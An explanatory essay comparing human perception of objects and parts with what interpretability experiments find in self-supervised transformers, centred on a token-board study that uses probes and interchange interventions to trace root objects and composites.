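# Do self-supervised transformers learn objects and parts the way people do?

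## The question, and how people organise objects into parts

A transformer is a type of neural network used for most current language models and many image models. It takes in data as a series of tokens, which may be pieces of words, small squares of an image or symbols on a board. Many transformers learn by self-supervised learning, in which the network predicts hidden pieces of the data or matches altered views of one picture, without being given labels such as "wheel" or "dog". Researchers have nonetheless found patterns inside the trained networks that seem to stand for objects, their parts and the wholes that the parts make up. How far those patterns resemble the way people organise what they see and think about is an open question.

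A person looking at a photograph of a bicycle sees one bicycle with two wheels, and can see each wheel as a rim, a hub and a set of spokes. Spoke, wheel and bicycle form a part-whole hierarchy, in which each is part of the next. A transformer receives the same photograph as a grid of perhaps two hundred squares called patches. A patch may contain a short stretch of spoke with some road behind it, but none contains the whole wheel, and nothing in the data marks which patches go together. If the trained network still represents the spoke patches as part of a wheel, and the wheel patches as part of a bicycle, it has learned to organise the image somewhat as a person does.

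A kind-of hierarchy orders things by category, whereas a part-of hierarchy relates a whole to its parts: a spaniel is a kind of dog, but a spoke is part of a wheel. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, give the series furniture, table, card table, in which "table" is at what psychologists call the basic level, the most informative one. Evidence for one hierarchy is not evidence for the other, though they are easy to confuse because both have levels. An image model that represents spaniels and terriers alike has learned something about kinds, but it may have done so from fur and colour, without representing a leg or an ear.

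### What a transformer does with tokens

An image transformer first cuts the picture into patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch's pixel values into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. It also adds information about the patch's position, which the later steps would otherwise ignore. A text transformer works in much the same way, except that it looks up the starting list for each word piece in a table.

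The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen or more in most models. Each layer begins with attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. From every embedding the layer computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token i with the key of token j, number by number, and adds up the products. A large sum means that token j should contribute a lot to token i. The layer converts these sums into weights that add up to one and gives token i the weighted mixture of all the values:

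weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

information added to token i = Σ_j weight(i, j) × v_j

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of dimensions in a query. A layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys. A small network then processes each embedding separately and passes the result to the next layer.

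Halfway up the stack, then, the embedding of a patch no longer describes that patch alone. A patch of spoke can carry information about the hub, the rim and the frame. The standard design keeps the same tokens from the first layer to the last, however, and has no slot for a wheel or a bicycle. If the network represents a wheel at all, it has to do so across the embeddings of the wheel's patches, for example by making them alike in some respect. (GLOM, a design that Geoffrey Hinton proposed, would give each level of the part-whole tree its own embeddings.)

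What the embeddings contain depends on how the network is trained. In masked reconstruction, developers hide some of the patches, often most of them, and train the network to restore them from the visible ones. In MAE (masked autoencoder), the error is the difference between the pixel values the network produces for the hidden patches and the true values. Training adjusts the network's weights over many pictures to reduce this error. Some text models learn to fill in hidden words in the same way, but those behind most chatbots learn to predict each word piece from the pieces before it.

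Self-distillation, the method of the DINO family of image models, works without restoring pixels. Developers make two altered views of one picture, say a crop that shows the whole bicycle and a crop that shows only its front wheel. A network called the student processes one view, and a copy of it called the teacher processes the other. Training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher follows slowly, by a running average of the student's weights:

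new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × student, with m just below 1

Self-distillation also needs a way to stop both copies of the network from giving the same output for every picture, because those outputs would match perfectly but carry no information about the picture. Masked reconstruction rewards a network for encoding information about what surrounds a patch, and self-distillation rewards it for outputs that stay the same when the picture is cropped differently. Neither method gives the network any information about where a part begins or ends.

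### Parts and wholes in human perception

Structuralist psychologists held that the mind assembles perceptions from elementary sensations. Gestalt psychologists answered that a whole differs in quality from anything one could predict from its parts, as Kimchi (2015) recounts in *The perception of hierarchical structure*. In 1977, Stephen Palmer described a visual object as a "multi-level hierarchical structure of parts and wholes" (quoted in Kimchi, 2015). A human body, for example, has a head, arms and legs, and the head has eyes and a nose.

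In an earlier conference paper, *The Nature of Perceptual Representation*, Palmer had worked through a figure made of a triangle and a rectangle that share one side. He represented it as a network with the whole figure at the top, the two shapes below it, then their lines, then the end points of the lines. Because the shared side belongs to both shapes, the network is not strictly a tree. Palmer kept a separate entry for each whole because wholes have properties that their pieces lack, such as the area that a triangle's three lines enclose together.

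He had evidence that people organise figures in this way. Experiments by Palmer and by Reed had shown that people find a "good" part, such as the triangle, much faster and more accurately than a "bad" part, such as a set of lines that straddles the triangle and the rectangle. Palmer also showed people two separated pieces and asked them to imagine sliding the right-hand piece onto the left-hand one until they knew what the combined figure looked like. This took more than twice as long with bad parts as with good parts, even when the pieces they moved were nearly identical. Palmer concluded that imagined movement alone could not explain the delay and that people had to regroup the lines to construct the finished figure.

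He argued that colour, size and position are properties of both the stimulus and its representation, whereas grouping into parts is a property of the representation alone, since two viewers can organise the same lines on paper differently. Any comparison with machines therefore needs evidence from behaviour or from inside the system, because measuring the picture cannot establish a part-whole hierarchy.

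### Where one part ends and the next begins

Palmer's figures have obvious parts, but most objects have no lines marking where one part ends and the next begins. *Parts of recognition* (Hoffman and Richards, 1984) uses geometry to predict where people divide them. When two solid shapes push into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease, like the one where a candle enters a cake. A visual system that divides objects along these creases will tend to separate pieces that could have existed separately and that often move separately.

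Many objects are smooth, so Hoffman and Richards extended the idea from creases to the places where a surface bends inward most sharply. For an outline, curvature is counted as positive where it bulges out from the object and negative where it dents in. Their minima rule divides the outline into parts wherever curvature is negative and at a local minimum.

Readers can check one of its consequences themselves. A dent on one side of a line is a bulge on the other, so the parts should change when figure and background swap. In a well-known drawing that shows either a goblet or two faces in profile, the same line divides into forehead, nose, lips and chin when seen as a face, but is cut in different places, into base, stem, bowl and rim, when seen as a goblet. In a drawing that shows either a rabbit or a duck, figure and background don't swap. The cuts stay in the same places, and the rabbit's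 ear becomes the duck's bill.

Hoffman and Richards also showed people a half-moon with a wavy edge and asked which of two other half-moons looked more like it. One had the same edge, but with figure and background reversed. The other had a mirrored edge with two of its parts swapped. Nearly all subjects chose the mirrored one, which kept the original part boundaries. Hoffman and Richards describe the experiment only briefly and rely mostly on drawings to support their argument.

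Xu and Singh (2002), in *Early computation of part structure*, later tested the rule more strictly by having people search displays for an odd shape. Subjects quickly found a shape segmented in the wrong places among shapes segmented at the minima, but they were slow at the reverse search. We would expect this asymmetry if vision divides shapes at the minima whether or not the task requires it. The rule also helps exclude pieces that are connected but don't seem like parts. Xu and Singh note that the upper half of a chair leg with a bit of the adjoining seat is one connected piece, but that it seems contrived to call it a part of the chair.

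The minima rule marks points on an outline but doesn't specify how to join them into cuts. Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman, in *Parsing silhouettes*, therefore add that people prefer the shortest cuts, other things being equal. Choosing a scale is a harder problem, which Hoffman and Richards leave unsolved. A nose is part of a face, and at a finer scale a wart may be part of the nose, so they accept that their rule gives a nested set of partitions.

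Regularity is another possible cue to parts, besides geometry. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Visual Scenes*, a 1998 conference paper, starts from the observation that the relations among an object's parts vary more than the internal structure of each part. A learner could in principle find parts by looking for what stays regular, without being told where they are. This is much closer to a self-supervised network's situation than a rule about curvature is.

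### Recognising objects from a few parts

Hoffman and Richards deliberately did not specify what parts look like, arguing that cylinders suit the limbs of animals but not faces, cars or shoes. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, kept their rule of dividing objects at concavities and proposed that vision matches each part to one of about 36 simple solids. He called these solids geons, and they include blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Vision can tell geons apart by properties of their edges that stay the same from most viewpoints, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel. An object is then described by its geons and the relations among them, so a cylinder with an arc on its side is a cup, while a cylinder with the same arc on top is a pail.

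A small set of geons can describe many objects because the same geons can be combined in different ways. Biederman calculated that two geons can be related in 57.6 ways, based on their relative size, whether one is above, below or beside the other, and three ways in which the join can vary. The number isn't whole because he judged that only 80% of objects have a defined top and bottom. With 36 geons, this gives 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600 possible objects with two geons, and 154 million with three. His generous estimate of the number of objects a person knows was 30,000. If objects are spread fairly evenly across these combinations, as he assumed, two or three geons should usually be enough to identify one.

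Biederman and his colleagues tested this by showing 48 people line drawings of 36 common objects, for a tenth of a second each, and asking them to name the objects. People were right almost 90% of the time when a drawing included only three or four of the six or nine components the object needed to look complete. One of these partial drawings showed an aeroplane with only a fuselage and two wings. Surface detail added little in other experiments, where people named colour photographs 11 milliseconds faster than line drawings but made 3.9% more errors.

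The contour-deletion experiment tested whether people can recognise objects when they can't make out the parts. Biederman and Blickle erased stretches of outline from drawings of 35 objects in two ways. In the recoverable versions, the gaps fell in the middle of lines, where a viewer can fill them by continuing a straight line or smooth curve. In the nonrecoverable versions, the gaps fell at the concavities, so that the remaining lines seemed to continue from one part into the next, as when the handle of a cup ran into its rim. The experimenters also altered corners and introduced misleading symmetries.

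People could hardly name the nonrecoverable drawings. The median error rate was 100%, and for most objects, five seconds of viewing did not help. Even subjects who had already seen and named the intact pictures failed on more than 60%. The recoverable drawings were hard to name at a tenth of a second, with 65% errors, but easy at longer exposures.

The nonrecoverable drawings had lost corners as well as parts, so the missing corners might have caused the failures. Biederman and Blickle ran a second experiment with 18 objects, removing 25, 45 or 65% of the outline, either at the corners or in mid-line, without creating false continuations. At the shortest exposure and heaviest deletion, people made more errors when corners were missing (54%) than when mid-line segments were (31%). At 750 milliseconds, errors were below 10% for both. False joins between parts are thus the more likely cause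 of the near-total failure in the first experiment.

This is good evidence that people need recoverable parts to name a line drawing. It is much weaker evidence for geons, because any theory that cuts objects at concavities would predict it. Biederman acknowledged that none of his experiments tested the particular set of geons, or even whether the number of components has a limit.

### Whether the whole comes first

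In Biederman's scheme, the visual system finds edges, then components, and only then the object. Navon (1977) argued in *Forest Before Trees* that vision works in the opposite order, from a rough whole to the details. He made large letters out of small ones, such as a large H composed of small S's, so both levels were equally familiar and neither could be predicted from the other.

In one of his experiments, people heard the name of a letter and pressed a key to identify it while one of these figures flashed on a screen. They responded more slowly when the large letter conflicted with the spoken one. The small letters had no significant effect, although letters of that size did interfere when they appeared alone. Only three of the subjects had noticed the small letters.

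In another of Navon's experiments, 14 people saw a large letter made of small letters for 40 milliseconds and had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. Identifying the large letter took 471 milliseconds when the small letters agreed with it and 477 when they conflicted, a negligible difference. Identifying the small letters took 581 milliseconds when the large letter agreed and 664 when it conflicted, so people could not ignore the large letter as they had the small ones. In a further experiment, people judged whether two briefly shown patterns were the same, and they detected differences in the overall arrangement more often than differences in the elements.

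Later work showed that this result depends on the conditions. Kimchi lists several under which the advantage of the whole weakens or reverses: figures wider than about 7 to 10 degrees of visual angle, long exposures, sparse elements, and above all a few large elements in place of many small ones. In her own experiments, she showed people a pattern for between 40 and 690 milliseconds, then two test figures to match, and measured whether the pattern sped up responses to figures with the same overall configuration or to figures with the same elements. When the pattern had many small elements, sharing its configuration sped up responses at short exposures, and sharing its elements did so only at longer ones. With a few large elements, the order was reversed.

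Kimchi's explanation is that many small elements close together are probably the texture of one surface, while a few large ones are probably separate objects or distinct parts. By that reasoning, a viewer might see the spokes of a bicycle wheel as texture and the two wheels as distinct parts. Another exception is four L-shaped corners that line up into a square, which people group quickly although they are few and large.

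The whole is also more than a blurred version of the picture. Kimchi describes two people with a brain injury that impairs their ability to integrate visual elements. They had normal sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns but had trouble seeing the overall shape of a figure made of many elements. This skill also takes years to mature. Between the ages of five and ten, children get better at searching for an overall shape made of a few large elements and for small elements within a crowded pattern. Their performance on the easy versions of both tasks doesn't change with age.

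Navon chose his letters because any small letter can fill the places in a large H. This makes them a limited model of objects, since a bicycle's wheel is not interchangeable with its other pieces. His experiments are therefore better evidence about levels of size than about parts in Palmer's or Biederman's sense.

### The objection from stored views

The vision researchers Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff dispute that people recognise objects by describing their parts. They argue that people store several views of a familiar object, each much as it looked from a particular viewpoint, and recognise a new image by relating it to those views. Someone who remembers how bicycles look from the side and the front would be slower to recognise one from an odd angle. If people instead store a list of geons and their relations, the angle should make little difference as long as the same geons are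 visible.

Experiments have supported both camps. Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein reported in 1993 that people recognised geons from new angles with little or no loss in performance. Five years later Tarr and colleagues measured modest losses even for single geons, and Biederman objected to their methods. Under an intermediate account, people rely more on views to tell members of a category apart and more on stable shape properties to decide which category an object belongs to.

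Worse recognition from new angles does not by itself show that parts are absent, because a stored view could contain parts, each with a position relative to the viewer. Hoffman and Richards had already raised a problem for stored views without parts. A template of an open hand fits a fist badly, so memory would need a separate template for every pose. Singh and Hoffman review the experiments in *Part-Based Representations of Visual Shape and Implications for Visual Cognition* (2001) and conclude that vision computes parts rapidly and early, though Hoffman is a party to the dispute.

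The philosopher Green (2015) argues from visual experience. People experience an object's structure as constant through certain changes in its geometry, and he argues that only a representation that makes the parts explicit could support this experience. He also thinks it plausible that vision uses several frames of reference at once, which would allow for the viewer's angle as well as the object's own structure. His argument concerns what seeing is like and does not settle which representation people use when they name an object in half a second.

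Researchers therefore have no agreed account of human vision to compare networks with. A network whose representation of a bicycle changes with the camera angle would be less like people if Biederman is right, but more like them if Tarr and Bülthoff are. Anyone who calls a network human-like needs to say which account they mean.

### What to look for in a model

The human research suggests five properties that a researcher could look for in a transformer.

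1. The network groups patches into objects. The patches of one bicycle share some mark that the patches of a second bicycle beside it lack, which is what researchers mean by binding. (People compare two features more easily when both lie on one object, an effect called the same-object advantage.)
2. Parts nest in wholes. Separate patterns for "wheel" and "bicycle" would not be enough. The network has to assign a patch of spoke to this wheel, and this wheel to this bicycle.
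3. The network reuses parts. A wheel has much the same representation on a bicycle, a pram and a cart, as the arc does in Biederman's cup and pail.
4. Arrangement matters. A heap of wheels, tubes and handlebars contains every part of a bicycle. If the network represents the heap and the bicycle alike, it has a list of parts without their configural shape, the shape that comes from how the parts fit together.
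5. The levels play a role in processing. The network's output depends on its representation of the wheel, and would change if that representation changed.

Claims about these properties come in three strengths. The weakest is that a level is readable. This means that a probe, a small classifier trained on the finished network's embeddings, can, for example, tell wheel patches from frame patches. Palmer pointed out that when people succeed at a task that needs certain information, it is hard to tell whether they had stored it explicitly or worked it out on demand. The same doubt applies to a network, because the probe may work out some of the information itself.

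To support the stronger claim that the network uses the level, researchers need to alter the representation of the wheel while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Success would establish the fifth property for that level and task. It would not show whether people do anything similar, since a network could rely on groups of patches that no person would call parts.

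The strongest claim is that the network works the way people do. Evidence for this must include signs that it succeeds and fails where people do. A network that resembled Biederman's subjects would still recognise a cup with gaps in the middle of its lines, but would fail to recognise it if equally large gaps made the handle seem to flow into the rim.

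## A small transformer trained on boards of tokens

In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) invented ten small objects and five larger ones composed of them, all made of symbols on a board. They trained a transformer to restore hidden symbols, then searched its embeddings for signs of both levels. Because they had invented the objects, they could check their findings against a known answer. Researchers who study image networks can't do this, since a photograph of a bicycle, for example, comes with no agreed list of its parts.

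The experiment was inspired by a parallel with people. According to the paper, human brains build an "abstract world model" because they have to predict the effects of actions and fill in what the senses miss, and they do so without being given the model's structure. A transformer that restores hidden tokens learns under a similar pressure, so it may form a similar model. The experiment tests whether it does, but it involved no human subjects, so the case for a resemblance to human thought still rests on analogy.

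### The boards and the network

A board is an 8×8 or 10×10 grid with one token in each cell. There are 10 background tokens, 10 object tokens and one token that marks a hidden cell. The tokens are only numbers, so their appearance gives the network no information about which of them go together.

Ferry and colleagues fix the objects before training starts. They make each of the 10 root objects by filling a three-by-three square with randomly drawn object tokens. The same token can appear several times in one object and in several different objects. They then make five composite objects, each a two-by-two arrangement of four root objects. Tokens, root objects and composites form a part-whole hierarchy, like spokes, wheels and bicycles.

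To produce a training example, a program covers the board with copies of one background token, places one or more objects at random positions, and hides some of the cells. The network outputs a probability for every possible token in a cell, and its error for that cell is

error = −log p(correct token)

The error is zero when the network gives the correct token a probability of one. Neither the boards nor the error contains a label for the object a token belongs to.

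The transformer is tiny, with three layers, two parallel attention calculations in each layer, and embeddings of 64 numbers. Every cell can take in information from every other cell. Ferry and colleagues depart from the standard design mainly by keeping each cell's position out of its embedding. They put the position in a separate list of 32 numbers, which they supply again at every step of processing. This leaves the embedding to represent what a token is and what it belongs to, which makes it easier to interpret and edit.

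Networks of this size restored every hidden token on new boards with one root object. When new boards had two root objects, the networks restored about 91% of them without a mistake. Both figures are medians over at least three training runs. The boards had new combinations of background, placement and hidden cells, but their objects had all appeared in training.

### How the embeddings change from layer to layer

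Ferry and colleagues looked for three features that different tokens might come to share: being background, belonging to a particular object, and having a particular position inside an object. They recorded the embeddings at 12 stages, four in each layer, and measured how similar two embeddings a and b were by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

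Background tokens already had similar starting embeddings, before any attention was applied. A background token is background on every board, so training can store that fact in the embedding table. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes something similar in networks trained to predict the next token, whose token embeddings reflect the variables that generated the data. In the boards experiment, the embeddings of background tokens stayed close together and separated only at the last stage, where the network has to output one particular token.

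The similarity was even greater when Ferry and colleagues compared only the 10 of each embedding's 64 numbers that best distinguished background from object tokens. Selecting numbers this way makes a higher similarity more likely, so the comparison of whole embeddings is better evidence.

The starting embedding table cannot encode which object a token belongs to, because the same token occurs in different objects. The network has to compute this from the surrounding tokens. Suppose object A contains tokens 14 and 17, and object B also contains token 14. The two copies of token 14 start with identical embeddings, while tokens 14 and 17 start with different ones. This pattern reversed at the attention steps, most strongly at the last, as copies of one token in different objects moved apart and different tokens in one object moved together. By the end of the last layer, the embeddings were grouped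 by token again.

This comparison used only visible tokens. The network had nothing to restore in those cells, so it could have carried the tokens unchanged from input to output. It changed them anyway, which suggests that they supply information to the hidden cells around them.

A probe could identify which object a visible token belonged to with almost perfect accuracy as early as the first attention step, well before the embeddings were closest together, so information can be readable from an embedding without dominating it.

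To test whether an object's abstraction covers more than one exact pattern of tokens, Ferry and colleagues trained a network on "fuzzy" objects, some of whose cells could hold one of several tokens, as when an eye is either open or closed. Each object had two versions. At the attention steps of the second and third layers, a probe trained to identify the objects from one version also identified them perfectly from the other. This shows that the network gave the two versions a shared representation. But the network, unlike the probe, had trained on both versions, so the test does not show how it would handle a version that was not in its training data.

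They used the same method to compare visible and hidden tokens. On boards with a quarter of the tokens hidden, they trained a probe on only the visible tokens and tested it on the hidden ones. The probe was more accurate at later stages, and it was perfect at the attention steps where the object's tokens had come together. A hidden cell inside object A therefore gets much the same mark as its visible neighbours, even though it starts with no information about its own content.

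Ferry and colleagues report that an object's abstraction also formed in networks trained on boards without any composites, though they don't show the data. If they are right, a recurring pattern of tokens is enough for the abstraction to form, and root objects don't have to help predict one another inside composites.

### Swapping one object for another

These results show what a probe can read from the network. To test whether the network uses that information, Ferry and colleagues ran interchange interventions, replacing part of one embedding with the corresponding part of another while the network was running.

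They prepared two boards with the same layout, one showing object A and the other object B, and hid the same cell of each object. They ran the network on both boards and stopped it at a chosen stage. They then took the numbers that seemed to encode the object in each hidden cell's embedding, swapped them between the boards, and let the network finish. If those numbers do encode the object, the network should fill in B's token on the board that shows A, and A's token on the board that shows B. Damaging an embedding would also cause mistakes, but would be unlikely to make the network fill in the other object's token.

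To choose which numbers to swap, they trained a probe to separate A from B and ranked the 64 numbers by how much weight the probe gave them. They report two swaps in detail, both made just after the last attention step. Swapping the top 10 to 20 numbers was enough to produce the wrong token, as predicted, compared with about 40 when they chose numbers at random.

The swap could have worked simply because B's embedding already contained the missing token and the swap copied it across. Ferry and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they ranked the numbers by how well they identified the token instead of the object, the effect at this stage was much weaker. When they replaced B's embedding with an average over many tokens of object B, which no longer identified any single token, the effect shrank only slightly. The network apparently combined "object B" with the position of the hidden cell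 to produce the token.

Across the whole network, the swaps had their strongest effect at the last attention step and immediately after it. They had little effect at the very end, so the network seems to stop using the object's identity by then.

Swaps at earlier stages also had less effect than expected from the probes. Ferry and colleagues had edited one of the nine cells, and the other eight still carried information about object A. Later attention steps could pass that information back to the edited cell and undo the change, an effect they call self-healing and others call self-repair. Early swaps became much more effective when they edited all nine tokens together. Editing all nine did not help when no attention steps remained, which fits this explanation. The repair does not require a special mechanism, because the attention that first passed information from neighbouring cells to the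 hidden cell would do so again.

So far they had exchanged individual numbers, but a network has no reason to store an object's identity in a few of them. It may store it along a direction, a particular mixture of all 64. Ferry and colleagues therefore built a new set of axes. They trained a classifier to separate A from B, took its direction as the first axis, removed that direction from the embeddings, trained another classifier on what was left, and continued until they had a full set. For an axis w of length 1, exchanging one component changes the embedding z of the hidden cell in A to

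z_A* = z_A + (w · z_B − w · z_A) w

and leaves everything at right angles to w as it was. In most of the cases where a swap could produce the wrong token, one such change often gave B's token a probability of at least one half. With individual numbers, it took 18 on average. That comparison covers only cases where both methods succeeded with fewer than 30 changes, so it shows how compact the representation is and not how often the swaps succeed.

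*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a related technique for language models, in which researchers train the rotation of the axes until swaps produce the output they predicted. Ferry and colleagues instead took their axes from classifiers that separate the objects, so they did not fit the axes to the effect they were testing.

For root objects, the network uses a representation of "object A" to select which token to restore, in a way that the experimenters could predict. This is stronger evidence than being able to read the object level from the network.

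### Separating the object from the position

To restore a hidden token from object A, the network needs to know both that the token belongs to A and which of A's nine cells it occupies, such as top left or centre. Ferry and colleagues found that a probe could read this position from hidden tokens in the second and third layers, except at the last attention step. Altering the position information at the end of the second layer or just after the last attention step changed the network's output.

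The network could keep a separate representation for each of the 90 combinations of object and position, or it could combine representations of the 10 objects and 9 positions, which would require fewer representations. Probes can help distinguish these possibilities when tested on combinations left out of their training. A probe trained to identify objects from tokens at eight positions was right every time on tokens at the ninth. A probe trained to identify positions from tokens of nine objects was right more than 80% of the time on the tenth. The network therefore represents an object in much the same way at every position, and a position in a similar but less uniform way across objects.

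People do something similar easily. Someone who recognises a wheel can also tell its top from its bottom, and "top" means the same thing for a wheel as for a face. But the network had trained on every combination of object and position, so it never had to apply a familiar position to an unfamiliar object.

Ferry and colleagues also extended the network to make its representations more accessible. After the main network has restored a board, a second network compresses the main network's final embeddings into a "sentence" of 16 places, each filled from a vocabulary of 128 learned "words". The main network then has to rebuild the whole board from the sentence alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and sentences that use few words.

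Most backgrounds, objects and board positions came to have a characteristic word. Ferry and colleagues composed sentences for more than 4,000 boards by adding up the average sentences for a chosen background, object and position. The network rebuilt the intended board in most cases, although about 15% of the words differed from those it would have used. In 500 further trials, they used one board to work out which words to change to replace, for example, the background. They then made the same change to the sentence for a different board, and this generally worked too.

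The words can evidently be recombined, but the design pushed the network toward this by forcing it to describe boards briefly in discrete symbols. The network also trained only on boards with one or two root objects, so its vocabulary can't be used to test whether it would describe a composite by its parts.

### Building composites out of root objects

Ferry and colleagues considered two ways a network could identify a composite. Under what they call the hierarchical representation hypothesis, it first identifies the root objects and then combines them, so level 2 abstractions depend on level 1 abstractions. Under the flat representation hypothesis, it identifies the composite directly from the individual tokens. A network could restore hidden tokens equally well either way, so its accuracy cannot be used to distinguish the two hypotheses.

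On an eight-by-eight board, a composite called A fills 36 cells, with root objects a and b in the top row and c and d below them. If the program hides nine of those 36 cells at random, each root object keeps about seven of its nine tokens on average. That is normally enough to tell which of the ten root objects it is, and therefore which tokens are missing, so the network doesn't need to represent A to fill them in.

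Now suppose the program hides the same number of cells, this time all nine cells of d. If the network had to guess among the ten root objects, all equally likely, it would be right one time in ten. But the other 27 cells are enough to determine the answer, because a, b and c in those places identify composite A, and A always has d at the bottom right.

On the hierarchical hypothesis, the network solves this in four steps:

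1. The visible tokens take on the level 1 abstraction for a, b or c.
2. The hidden tokens combine these into the level 2 abstraction for A.
3. "Composite A" together with "bottom right" gives the level 1 abstraction for d.
4. "Root object d" together with a cell's position inside it, such as the centre, gives the token.

Whether a network represented composites depended on which cells the program hid during training. When the program hid only scattered tokens, probes could not reliably identify the composite, and the network failed to use it to restore a fully hidden root object. When the program also hid whole root objects, one at a time, probes could reliably identify the composite and the network used it to restore the hidden object. This is what the example would suggest, since a network can fill scattered gaps using the rest of each root object. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via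 Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that the share of an image hidden and the size of the hidden patches determine the level of structure a network can recover.

Ferry and colleagues then examined boards with one root object fully hidden. A probe could identify the root object perfectly in the visible tokens from the first attention step onwards, and the composite in the hidden tokens from the second. The levels should appear in this order if the network combines root objects into composites, but the order alone is weak evidence that it does.

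They also tested whether the network uses the composite's identity. In all nine hidden tokens, they replaced the numbers that seemed to encode A with averages from another composite, whose root objects were e, f, g and h. If those numbers encode the composite, the network should fill the gap with h instead of d. The replacement had this effect at the second attention step. At later stages, probes could still identify the composite, but replacing it made little or no difference. A researcher relying on probes alone would have overestimated how long the network uses this information.

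The main test of the two hypotheses intervened at the stage before the composite appears. Ferry and colleagues shifted the embeddings of the visible tokens along a single direction so that they indicated the wrong root object. Probes confirmed that the tokens were still identifiable. If the flat hypothesis were true, the network should still have arrived at the right composite, but the composite probe's accuracy fell sharply in all four training runs they present. The network therefore needed the level 1 abstractions to form those at level 2.

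They also made the opposite change, replacing each visible token's embedding with the average embedding of its root object. This removed the individual tokens and kept the root object. The composite still appeared, but not when they used averages from the wrong root objects. Level 1 abstractions were therefore sufficient as well, although the network still received every cell's position through a separate channel.

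These two results are strong evidence against the flat hypothesis for this network. Their weakness is that both relied on a probe to measure the outcome. Ferry and colleagues showed separately that replacing the composite changes the restored tokens, so the evidence for the full sequence from root objects to composite to output comes from several experiments that each tested one step.

The evidence that the network then unpacks the composite into the hidden root object is weaker. The test was to edit the hidden tokens at the second attention step, altering either the composite or the root object, and measure how well a probe could identify the root object later. Altering the composite reduced the probe's accuracy more than altering the root object in two of four runs, and the effects were similar in the other two. Changes in random directions reduced accuracy little or not at all.

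However, it was easier to alter the root object without disturbing the composite than the reverse. Some of the damage from editing the composite may therefore have come from accidentally removing information about the root object. Ferry and colleagues could not test sufficiency for this step either, because the hidden tokens need their positions as well as the composite.

### How close this comes to human part-whole perception

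The clearest difference from people is that the network's level 2 abstraction appears only in the hidden tokens. Probes for the composite did poorly on the visible tokens at every stage. The nine hidden tokens of d encode composite A, but the 27 visible tokens around them do not, or at least not in a form that a simple probe can read. In Ferry and colleagues' scheme, visible and hidden tokens share a level 2 abstraction, but this part of the scheme did not hold. By analogy, the network would represent the bicycle in the gap left by a missing wheel but not in the frame.

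People can see a whole even when nothing is missing from it. Navon's large letters, for example, were complete and still affected responses. People can also use their grouping of the parts for other purposes, such as comparing or imagining them, whereas the network's composite is a short-lived step towards restoring tokens.

The boards are also a very limited test of composition. Four places and ten root objects allow 10,000 arrangements if root objects can repeat. Ferry and colleagues trained the network on five of these and tested it on the same five, so it could have learned a five-entry table of which root objects go with which composite. Looking up a whole by its parts is still hierarchical processing, but a person who knows wheels, tubes and handlebars can also make sense of a vehicle they have never seen. In Biederman's theory of recognition, parts are useful because they can be combined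 in new ways, and a network that could not handle a sixth composite would lack this ability.

It is also unclear whether the representation of A depends on how its root objects are arranged or only on which ones are present. Each composite always had its root objects in the same places, and Ferry and colleagues did not report what happens when a, b, c and d change places. Nor did they report whether a probe that identifies a root object in one composite works in another. If it did, that would show directly that the network reuses its representations of parts.

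The object membership they report is also closer to membership in a kind of object than in an individual object. Their probes distinguish tokens of object A from tokens of object B, and most of the analyses used boards with only one root object. If a board contained two copies of A, the same mark could appear on both, so these results do not establish binding.

The narrowness of the task is a greater limitation than the small number of runs. The tests of necessity and sufficiency agreed across four networks, each with its own random starting point and set of objects. Ferry and colleagues describe their work on composition as qualitative case studies. They report several supporting results only as "data not shown", including those from the networks trained without composites, the repeat runs of the composite probes, and the two runs in which editing the composite had no greater effect than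 editing the root object.

### Later experiments on attention and grouping

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but later experiments bear on parts of the result. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), for instance, reports that the first layer of a text-style transformer encodes the hidden parent of each pair of tokens in sequences generated from a tree.

*SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) tests how well different kinds of network infer wholes from parts. Its artificial images contain lines that make up characters, which can in turn make up words. In one task, the networks received no image, only the exact position and shape of each line in one to three characters, listed in random order. They had to identify the characters and their positions. A network based on attention, with at least two layers, made errors less than a tenth as large as those of the alternatives.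 With one layer it lost this advantage, even when its width was doubled.

This makes it more plausible that attention is well suited to going from root objects to composites. Ferry and colleagues found composites only from the second attention step, which may be relevant. Levi and van der Wilk's result is not a replication, because they trained their networks on the correct answers, whereas a self-supervised network has to discover that there are characters at all.

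They also found that an older design, built to represent parts and wholes, was worse at finding the parts in an image than at combining them into wholes. Boards of tokens avoid this difficulty. Every cell contains one clean symbol, every root object is a square of the same size, and nothing is rotated, shaded or partly hidden. A network that works from photographs has to interpret each patch before it can group patches together.

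The experiment most similar to the boards experiment uses Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next step in records of a program solving puzzles. Each token stands for one digit in one cell. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes), and every group must contain each digit once. The groups are wholes with cells as their parts. Every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box, so these wholes and parts don't form a tree.

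The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow used probes to compare how it represented cells and groups (rows, columns and boxes). Probes for the digit in a cell reached at most about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a group reached 100% in the middle layers. They also used probes for which digits were still possible in a cell. The directions these probes used were similar for cells that shared one group, more similar for cells that shared two, and almost unrelated for cells that shared none.

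They tested whether the network used this information with an intervention much like the single-direction swap on the boards. In 300 puzzles, they edited the embedding to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's preferred move changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit in the third or fourth layer, the new move was valid about three times out of four, which suggests that the edit redirected the calculation without breaking it.

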